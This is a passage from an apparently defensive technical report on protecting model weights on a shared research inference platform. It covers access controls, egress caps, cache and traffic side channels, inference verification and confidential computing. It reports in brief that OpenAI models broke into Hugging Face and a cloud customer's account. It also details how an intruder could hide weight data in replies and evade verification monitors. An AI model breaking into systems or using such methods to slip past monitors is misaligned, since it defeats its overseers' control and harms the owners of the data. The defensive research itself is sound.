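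NEAR AI serves open models, so there were no secret weights to steal. On a platform with a proprietary model, an attacker with the same access could probably have copied it. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), the company hasn't identified the flaw by CVE number, so it is unclear whether this was another pickle flaw or whether closing an internal port would have stopped the attack.

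Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026, and neither is known to have involved an inference-server flaw. In the first, intruders used internal company credentials to enter customer accounts. The company said this affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The second began at a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders moved from there to Fireworks's development machines and ran their own workload on them.

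The first Fireworks break-in seems the closest of these cases to weight theft, judging by the phrase "incomplete models". The break-in suggests that a platform that hardens only its inference software neglects an easier way in, through the accounts of people who already have access.

### Logins and keys

An ordinary second factor, such as a six-digit code, doesn't stop a convincing fake login page, because the victim types the code into the page and the attacker passes it on to the real site. A hardware security key or passkey signs a challenge tied to the real site's address, so a signature collected by a fake site won't work on the real one.

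The evidence for requiring hardware security keys is unusually good. In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar text messages to employees of Twilio and Cloudflare. They got into Twilio's systems. Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers got no further because the company required security keys. In a 2019 study, Google and academic researchers found that text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, while security keys blocked all of them.

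A security key protects only the login. After login, the user's software holds a token, a string that grants access to whoever presents it. API keys work the same way, and attackers prefer to steal tokens and API keys. Google investigators cited by Greig saw thieves with stolen access to AI models run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, reported in 2025 that 70% of the secrets it had found in 2022 still worked.

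A key that expires after an hour limits this damage, since a thief who finds yesterday's key in an old log can't use it. Expiring keys won't stop an intruder who controls the researcher's laptop and can request new keys from it. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of short-lived keys, so the evidence for them comes from incidents in which long-lived keys did harm.

### A gateway in front of a private network

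In a sound layout, only the gateway has a public address. The inference servers have private addresses, accept connections only from the gateway, and can't open connections to the internet. An outsider then can't send anything to an internal port, even if the software listening on it has a flaw. This layout would have protected an LMCache operator during the nine days without a patch.

A firewall doesn't protect the server from an attacker who is already inside the network. JFrog warned that a firewall around LMCache only lowers the risk, because any machine that can still connect can run code on the server. The workers should therefore also authenticate to one another with HMAC or certificates, and they shouldn't share a network with office computers or researchers' notebooks.

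The gateway also needs defending. NGINX, a web server that many operators use as a gateway, received fixes in November 2026 for five flaws with severity scores of 9.2 out of 10. *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one flaw was ten years old and that researchers had shown it let attackers run code without logging in. LiteLLM, a gateway made for AI models, was the target of two supply-chain attacks in 2026, in which attackers plant malicious code in software that others install. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that after the first attack, in March, investigators linked a stolen 153 GB archive to 2,488 corporate domains. A platform should assume that attackers may one day take over its gateway, and keep the weights' decryption key and the administrators' credentials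 off that machine.

### Weight files and other people's code

Many older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, which ran it on its shared inference service. This gave them access that could have exposed other customers' models. Hugging Face had already developed an alternative format, safetensors, which stores a short description of the arrays followed by the raw numbers and contains no executable code. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed safetensors in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

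A format without executable instructions still needs a program to read it, and that program can have bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a memory error in the llama.cpp code that reads GGUF, its own weight format. An earlier fix to the same source file had missed some cases. Such bugs hardly matter to a platform that loads only the owner's file, but they do matter once users can upload their own adapters or models.

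Code that researchers write is more dangerous than files they upload, because the platform has to run it. Operators usually run it in a container, which gives a program its own view of the file system and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A flaw in the kernel or the container software can let the program escape the container.

GPUs make this worse because a container needs special software to reach them. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266 in NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU containers. A setup program that ran with full privileges on the host accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could take over the machine. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were susceptible. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, and had fixed a similar one the year before.

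GPU memory can also leak data. In January 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in which GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small, fast region of memory between programs. On one AMD card, a second program could collect about 181 MB per query to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The researchers didn't find the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs.

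Stronger sandboxes slow programs down. gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. *The True Cost of Containing*, a 2019 study by Young and colleagues, found that system calls took 2.2 times as long as normal under gVisor and opening files took 216 times as long. Long GPU computations make few such calls, so they should slow down much less. A virtual machine gives each user a separate kernel with moderate overhead.

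The simplest arrangement is to run researchers' code on machines that don't hold the weights and let it query the model over the network, as any other user would. An attacker who escapes the sandbox then reaches a machine with nothing secret on it. Some studies of a model's internals can't be done this way.

### Patching and logging

A monthly maintenance window is too slow for patching an exposed server, because attackers have become much faster at using newly published flaws. Google's Mandiant unit found that, among flaws that attackers used, the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks, found that nearly a third of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were disclosed.

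AI has since made flaws easier to find. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that the developers of Valkey, a database that many web services use as a cache, published five security advisories in their first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, almost four times the earlier monthly rate. In one fortnight three researchers independently reported the same bug. Attackers can use AI too. AI agents exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images, before a fix existed, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA flagged it in November, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

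Installing every update automatically is also risky. On 21 October 2026 attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. It was available for an hour and 44 minutes on PyPI, the main library of Python packages, and for just over two and a half hours as a Docker image. Markovic lists "latest" among the affected image tags, so a system set to fetch the newest image would have installed it. Operators can avoid this by pinning each component to an exact version, identified by a cryptographic hash of its contents. They can then install urgent security fixes within a day, after reading the advisory, and wait a week before installing routine releases.

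LiteLLM's developers ran a copy of their own software that was open to the internet and logged the full text of responses, some of which contained engineers' access tokens. The company believes that the attackers took the tokens from those logs and used them to enter three engineers' accounts. They changed the release process with one account, approved the change with the second and deleted the records with the third. Requiring a second person's approval does not help when an attacker holds both people's tokens. NEAR AI's logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

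A platform still needs logs to determine what an intruder took and to notice accounts that are collecting answers for distillation. But the software should strip keys and tokens from log entries before writing them, and send a second copy to a machine where the inference servers' administrators can't delete it.

### What users can learn about one another

Five hundred researchers who share one model may be competitors, and some will be working on unpublished ideas or confidential data. They can learn things about each other without breaking into any system.

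Caching can leak what other users have submitted. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse stored intermediate results. Reading a 4,000-token prompt takes the example model about 5.6 × 10^14 operations. If the GPUs together sustain 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second, a cache hit saves about a third of a second, which anyone can measure over the internet. An attacker who suspects that a colleague has submitted a certain text can send the same text and see whether the reply starts early. This works best for confirming a guess, such as which of ten names appears in a known form.

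*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, a 2025 paper by Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching. The researchers detected it at eight, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, one customer's prompts sped up another's. The timings also showed that an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, had a decoder-only architecture, which the company hadn't published. The leak can therefore expose the model owner's proprietary information too. After the researchers notified the providers, at least five made changes, and some of them stopped sharing the cache between organisations.

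vLLM lets an operator attach a "salt", an extra value that becomes part of the cache's index, so that only requests with the same salt share entries. The main cost is memory. In the example model, each cached token takes about 0.33 MB, so a 4,000-token prompt takes 1.3 GB. If 50 research groups each keep their own copy of that prompt, they use 66 GB. Four GPUs with 80 GB each have 180 GB left after loading the weights, so this is a noticeable loss, although the server can discard the copies of groups that aren't active.

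A less strict scheme isolates only text that looks private. Chu and colleagues tested one in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, also from 2025. Their scheme blocked 94% to 97% of timing attacks and achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of full isolation. For a platform with a few dozen groups, full isolation is simpler and doesn't depend on software to recognise what is private.

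Cache software can also mix up entries. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, which shortened image identifiers to 16 bits. That allows only 65,536 values, so in a set of about 300 random images, two would more likely than not share an identifier. An attacker could use a shared identifier to corrupt cached entries, though GitLab rates this as difficult. Before version 0.30.0, a malformed salt could also crash a vLLM server connected to LMCache.

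Answers can also leak to an attacker who can watch a user's network traffic, for instance over shared Wi-Fi. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

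Several providers began padding their messages, but McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (November 2025) that message sizes and timings still reveal a conversation's topic. They tested 28 models and trained a classifier to pick out conversations about money laundering. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, the classifier raised no false alarms for many of the models and still found 5% to 20% of the target conversations. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a response. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping tokens and injecting false packets, and each weakened the attack but did not stop it. Padding uses extra bandwidth, and grouping makes the text appear in bursts.

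A research platform has the easier option of sending each finished answer in one piece, because scripts that run thousands of queries don't need it word by word. An observer then sees only the answer's total length and how long it took.

### What the example platform should do first

This section lists measures that protect the weights before those that protect users from each other. Among measures of similar value, the cheaper ones come first.

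1. Scan the platform from an outside connection and close every port except the gateway's. This takes an afternoon and removes an outsider's direct route to flaws like the one in LMCache. Then block the inference servers from opening connections to the internet.
2. Give security keys to everyone who can administer the servers or change their software. For 15 people with two keys each, at about $50 a key, this costs $1,500.
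3. Update the serving software, pin every component and turn off unused features. One named person should follow the security advisories and have permission to restart the service without waiting for a committee.
4. Remove keys and tokens from the logs, and copy the logs to a separate machine.
5. Replace the 500 researchers' permanent API keys with short-lived ones, issued after they log in through their universities. This comes after the administrators' logins because a thief with a researcher's key can query the model but can't copy the file.
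6. Give each research group its own cache salt, and send answers whole unless a user asks for streaming.

Where sandboxing falls in this order depends on whether users can run code. A platform that accepts only text can leave it until later. If researchers already run their own code on the machines that hold the weights, moving that code elsewhere comes first, before the port scan, because those researchers, and any attacker who takes over one of their accounts, are already past the gateway. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also gained access to a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

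## Limiting how much data can leave the server

An intruder who gets past the gateway and can read the weights in the GPUs' memory still has to move 140 GB to a machine elsewhere. That takes under two minutes over a data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or network in a given time, and a low enough cap could make the same transfer take years.

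### The argument for a cap

The case rests on four premises:

1. The weight file is large, and a thief needs nearly all of it.
2. Text replies are small.
3. The platform can therefore set a cap just above its honest traffic, and a theft that stays under the cap takes a long time.
4. Given a long time, the defenders will notice the theft and cut the connection.

A daily cap would work well for the example platform, whose 500 users each receive about 20,000 tokens a day. At 4 bytes a token, the platform sends out 40 MB a day. If the cap is 80 MB, an intruder can use the remaining 40 MB a day, and copying the model file would take 3,500 days, or more than nine years, by which time few people would want the model.

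Large services are more exposed because an attacker can combine spare capacity across machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had 40 MB a day to spare, copying out the whole example model would take under nine hours. The cap therefore has to apply to everything that leaves the site, including backups and logs copied elsewhere.

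The intruder must also be unable to raise the cap. A setting on the inference server is useless once someone has taken over that server. A separate firewall is better, and a slow cable is better still. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a cable's bandwidth limits theft even when security protocols fail. A serial line running at 19,200 bits a second carries at most 207 MB a day. That is enough for the platform's busy hours, but the weight file would take nearly two years to pass through it.

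Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, turn the argument into a formula for an intruder who can't send raw pieces of the file, because the platform inspects outgoing traffic and lets only normal-looking replies through. The intruder has to hide the weights inside replies to accounts that an accomplice controls:

days = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of a reply that can carry hidden data. For text, Brown and colleagues put s at about 0.1. If the thief controlled all 500 accounts on the example platform, extracting the uncompressed file would take 35,000 days, or about 96 years. With ten accounts, it would take about 4,800 years.

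Slowing a theft helps only if someone is watching for it. If the defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, it succeeds with probability (1 − p) raised to the number of days it takes. Brown and colleagues assume p is 0.1%, reasoning that a careful attacker would keep it low. At that rate, a 3,500-day theft has a 3% chance of success, and a 250-day theft has a 78% chance. If the defenders can raise p to 1%, the 250-day theft's chance of success falls to 8%.

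### How far a thief can shrink the file

Services compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later. Brown and colleagues exploit this difference. They cut each layer's weights into small groups and use a clustering algorithm to build a codebook, a short list of typical groups. For each group, the compressed file stores the position of the closest codebook entry instead of the group's own numbers. They then compress the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the weights from the codebook and trains the model briefly to repair the damage.

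The measure of damage here is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. The table applies the compression levels from the experiments to the example model, assuming 40 MB a day of spare capacity and no need to hide the data.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the example model | Days to copy | Result on the model that Brown and colleagues compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
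| 16 (uncompressed) | 140 GB | 3,500 | No loss |
| 3.01 | 26 GB | 658 | Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 65.5% |
| 1.5 | 13 GB | 328 | Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% |
| 1.15 | 10 GB | 252 | Qwen2-1.5B fell from 56.5% to 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 5 GB | 127 | Qwen2-1.5B fell from 56.5% to 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 GB | 22 | Llama-3-70B, not tested on any task |

When compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then repaired by retraining, the small Qwen model was almost as good as the original. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Brown and colleagues also gave the same training to a model with randomly initialised weights, which scored 25.6%, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

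The larger Qwen model did much worse, but its repair training used only 50 million tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B stayed very close to the originals even at 0.1 bits. But they measured closeness by average squared error, which is small for any layer whose weights are small, and they didn't check whether the model could still answer questions. The 22-day figure is therefore a warning about what might be possible. A cautious platform should plan for the 10 GB file and about eight months.

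The effect is larger for a big commercial service. Brown and colleagues estimated the factors for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts. With text alone, their formula gives 6,000 days to steal the full file and 188 days to steal one compressed 32-fold. Compression also raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If each user also receives one picture a day, the thief could steal the compressed file in under four days. A platform that adds images to a text service loses much of the protection its cap provides.

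Researchers have also tried to protect the weights by changing them. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. In another scheme, first proposed by Shlegeris, the server keeps rotating its weight matrices in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker who knows about the rotation can largely undo it with standard linear algebra, at least for a single layer, but reassembling a whole model proved much harder.

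The last idea was a watermark, a hidden 128-bit label recording where and when a copy of the weights was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and helps an owner trace a theft afterward. The label survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but Brown and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Compressing the weights to about one bit each would probably disturb the label far more than that training did.

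### Which laboratories limit egress

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes these as the most specific to protecting weights of more than 100 security controls. The limits weren't yet as low as the company wanted, but it expected that over time they would make it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even for an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems. Anthropic reported that, as a side benefit, setting the limits forced its staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

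In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among its notable controls on weights. Its models take up several terabytes, so copying one out under a given limit would take longer than copying a smaller model. But Anthropic also has far more traffic than a research platform, so its limit has to be higher.

OpenAI also describes controls on where data can go. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the company's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved destinations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI put more barriers between risky workloads and the internet after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. These measures don't limit how much data can go to an approved destination, and an inference server always has at least one, because it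 must send its replies somewhere.

No laboratory seems to have published a case in which a bandwidth cap stopped a theft, or a test in which hired attackers tried to get around one. For now, support for caps rests on arithmetic and expert judgement.

### RAND's secure data centre

A platform that adds a cap on outgoing data to an ordinary data centre has to find and block every other way data could leave. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes designing the whole building to protect the weights. The facility would run finished models and be designed to meet SL5, the top security level.

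The design divides the system into strict partitions and uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One way to make a diode is to put a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. If prompts come in through one diode and answers go out through another, the incoming line can't leak anything, and the defenders can focus on capping and inspecting the outgoing one. RAND also wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that the protocols between partitions behave as specified.

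A facility like this is inconvenient to run and to use. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the main constraints, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how such constraints arise. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young set out to protect an AI data centre against a state by removing every process step and feature it could do without. Their design has intermittent service that tolerates delays, custom equipment, no networking and as few people on site as possible. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

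Some researchers could work over a slow connection, such as those who submit 5,000 prompts in the evening and collect the answers the next day. But because the software is fixed, they couldn't add new analysis tools, and nobody could patch a flaw within a day. Security would therefore have to come from running very little software and having very few ways to reach the facility.

RAND says its design needs only proven technology and that construction could start now. But it also recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so the design has not yet been tested in practice. Anthropic has some experience with a less extreme version. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its staff down and planned to run some inference in isolation soon,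 according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It had put off the matching physical security.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would isolate training and research too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes building the restriction into the processor. The proposed accelerator would have no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy the weights, and fixed pathways would keep the weights away from the area that handles inputs and outputs. Making such hardware tamper-proof against a state is still a research problem, and leading firms estimate it will take 18 months to four years.

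### Recomputing the replies on a second machine

Even in RAND's building, the server has to send answers to users. An intruder who controls the inference server can hide data in those answers by choosing between words that sound equally natural, such as "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The reply reads normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary account decodes it. Filters that look for strange text will miss the hidden data.

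Inference verification detects data hidden in a model's output by checking that the server chose each token correctly. A model's choice of words looks random, but the server generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. In one common method, the server adds a random amount to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "big" has probability 0.6 and "large" has 0.4, so their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. If the seed produces the random amounts 0.3 and 0.9, the totals are −0.21 and −0.02, and the server must choose "large". Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and see that something is wrong if the server sent "big".

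In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in November 2025, the API server logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the replies. The verification server reads the prompt and the finished reply in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position and typically runs three to ten times as fast as generating the reply token by token. The example platform could check every reply, since a day's 10 million reply tokens would take about 15 minutes on hardware like its own four GPUs, plus the time to read the prompts.

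Verification is imperfect because even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different outputs. GPUs add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, this made the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. An intruder can still hide data at these positions, sending one bit wherever the verifier would accept either of two tokens and nothing where it would accept only one. Adding up these bits over a reply gives an upper bound on the leak, however the intruder encodes the data.

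Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they calculated that an intruder could extract less than 0.5% of the data they otherwise could, a slowdown of at least 200 times. With that slowdown, the 10 GB version of the example model would take 138 years to leak instead of 252 days, and the 0.9 GB version would take 12 years.

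These results assume that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of replies, and cannot tamper with the log or predict which replies the verifier will check. They also assume that the verification server is uncompromised, although it too holds a copy of the weights, which makes it another target. Rinberg and colleagues also note that an intruder might find prompts that produce more near-ties than normal conversations do.

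False alarms are a more practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in their list of contributions. Their classifier judges single tokens, so the example platform would have up to 100,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Even 1,000 is far more than a small team could investigate. Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

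### Monitoring that never has to stop

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a method for combining that evidence. A fixed alarm rule will eventually go off on legitimate traffic if it runs for long enough. This method keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

The monitor works like a gambler betting against the claim that the server is honest. The operator first measures how often honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch, one where the two leading tokens weren't close to tied. The monitor's score starts at 1 and changes after every reply. If the honest rate is 5% and the monitor makes the largest bet allowed, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5 and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic these bets don't win on average, so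 by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, or 0.5%. The other 0.5% covers the risk that the operator measured the honest rate wrongly. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close to tied".

The test used four models and 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. No honest stream triggered it. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 classifier labelled dangerous. That rule missed this attack every time and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. The 200-fold slowdown therefore depends on adding up weak evidence well.

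An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because he can see where the near-ties are and change tokens only there. The monitor caught this attack on Qwen3-32B in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught nothing within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest replies from that model already contain many mismatches, which make the intruder's changes harder to detect. An intruder can presumably read the seed on a server that picks its own tokens, so platforms should plan for this version of the attack.

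A leak of 0.030 bits per token is too slow to extract a large file. If every reply on the example platform carried hidden data at this rate, 38 KB would leak per day, and the 10 GB file would take more than 700 years. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the prompts, model and software stay the same as during calibration. All of these change on a research platform, so the operator would have to recalibrate often.

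Warr, a co-author of both papers, works at Anthropic, which has built its own prototype. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the prototype runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic to detect tampering in transit. The signatures have caught one problem so far, a rare and harmless glitch. That shows the method can run at scale, but not how well it works against attackers.

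### What a cap cannot stop

An attacker can distill a model from its ordinary answers, without any hidden data. These answers pass any replay because the model really did write them. A single user who receives 20,000 tokens a day collects 7.3 million in a year, which is only 29 MB.

A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop small secrets from leaking. At the leak rate the monitor missed, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens to send, less than half of one user's daily allowance. If that key decrypts a stored copy of the weights that the thief can reach by another route, the cap on the inference server doesn't protect the weights. Platforms should keep keys off the inference machines wherever possible and, after a suspected break-in, replace any key that was on the affected machine.

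The cap also does not apply to copies held elsewhere, such as the owner's original, any backups, and the copy that the verification server needs.

Finally, the whole argument assumes that honest traffic is small, which stops being true once researchers download activations in bulk.

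## Hiding the weights from the machine's operator

Confidential computing aims to stop the people who administer an inference server from reading the weights in its memory. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. A company could then, in principle, let a university host its model without having to trust the university's administrators.

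### From encrypted file to encrypted reply

Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from what each party wants. The owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the provider and the users. The users want to hide their prompts and answers from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to be able to assure both that it can't see either. With a university as the provider, a design that meets all three requirements works like this:

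1. The owner and the university agree on the program that will run the model. Both read its source code and compile it, then compare the results, so neither can slip in a hidden feature. They still have to trust the compiler and any outside libraries.
2. The owner encrypts the weight file and sends it to the university's storage. The decryption key stays on the owner's key server. The owner has to trust its own staff, who can still reach an unencrypted copy.
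3. The university starts a confidential virtual machine, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The GPU starts in a confidential mode of its own, with debugging turned off. Everyone has to trust the chipmakers to have built this correctly.
4. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The GPU produces a similar signed report. This step is called attestation. The virtual machine adds a new public key to its report. The owner has to trust that nobody has extracted a signing key from a chip.
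5. The owner's key server checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. It then encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can read it. A mistake in the checking code could release the key to an impostor.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The owner now depends on the serving software, because a flaw in it can let an intruder inside the protected area, as happened at NEAR AI.
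7. A researcher's software checks the attestation too, and encrypts her prompt so that only the virtual machine can read it. The reply comes back the same way. She has to trust the program not to keep a copy, unless she can read its source code.

Attestation is quick. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a processor and GPU together took 1.16 seconds, although the test skipped one signature check because the processor was a pre-production model.

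### Lending a model to a university

Suppose 15 people at the university can administer the servers. With ordinary hosting, any of them could copy the 140 GB file. Here they handle only an encrypted version, and they can switch off the virtual machine but not look inside it. The company can end the loan by shutting down the server and refusing to release the key again, so it doesn't have to rely on the university to delete anything.

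The company has to run the key server itself, because whoever runs it can decrypt the weights. A cloud provider's key service is more convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder with the company's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. RAND's two highest security levels go further and require the key to be generated and stored inside the trusted execution environment.

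Ordinary management tools can undo the protection. Many computing centres run their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running program. Schambach and colleagues point out that this also works inside a confidential virtual machine and gives the administrator full control. Their system releases keys only to the attested application, not to the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that copy out its memory.

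Patching also becomes slower. Every update changes the program's hash, so the company has to approve the new version before the server can get the key. The company also has to revoke approval of the old version, or an attacker could run it, exploit its known flaw and collect the weights. To install urgent fixes within a day, the platform needs someone at the company who can approve them that fast.

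### The cost in speed

The performance loss in the 2026 benchmarks ranges from almost none to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU and ran two open models with and without confidential mode. In confidential mode, total throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They recommend reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

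Schambach and colleagues measured an overhead of 63% on the newer H200 when an 8-billion-parameter model handled one request at a time, and 35% when it handled 64 at once. They attribute the overhead to encrypted copying between the processor and the GPU.

The best results come from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used one server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only the confidential setting between runs. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, but NVIDIA reports a similar result of up to 98% of normal speed. With unmodified serving software, however, the small Qwen3-8B model lost 34% to 39% on the same hardware.

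The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down at all. The loss comes from communication, in three places:

- **Commands to the GPU.** Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. In one test vLLM did this about 185 times per generation step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step of 4.5. Software can instead record the whole sequence and launch it with one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.
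- **Copying tokens back.** The GPU normally starts its next step while the processor is still collecting the last token. In confidential mode it waits. A software patch moves the copying to a separate worker, and with this patch a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less.
- **Traffic between GPUs.** Encrypting these links costs 10% to 18% of their bandwidth, mostly while the model reads a prompt. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% when it wrote 256 tokens per reply, but only 1% when it wrote 2,048. Using fewer GPUs also helps.

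Much of the loss on the older GPUs may therefore be a software problem too, though neither of those studies tested the patched software.

A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the example model fits on one and avoids the third cost. The model's 500 users receive 10 million tokens a day, an average of 116 per second. A platform with so little traffic could probably tolerate even a 20% loss of speed, so speed is a weak reason for a research platform to reject confidential computing.

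### Boards between the processor and its memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. A fourth followed in September 2026. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

| Attack | What it defeated | Memory type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
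| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's attestation | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $200 |

SGX is an older Intel design that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Current servers use DDR5 memory, so TEE.fail and DDRop matter most to a new platform.

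These attacks exploit shortcuts that let server processors encrypt very large memories quickly. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The processor also can't tell whether it is reading the latest data or an old copy.

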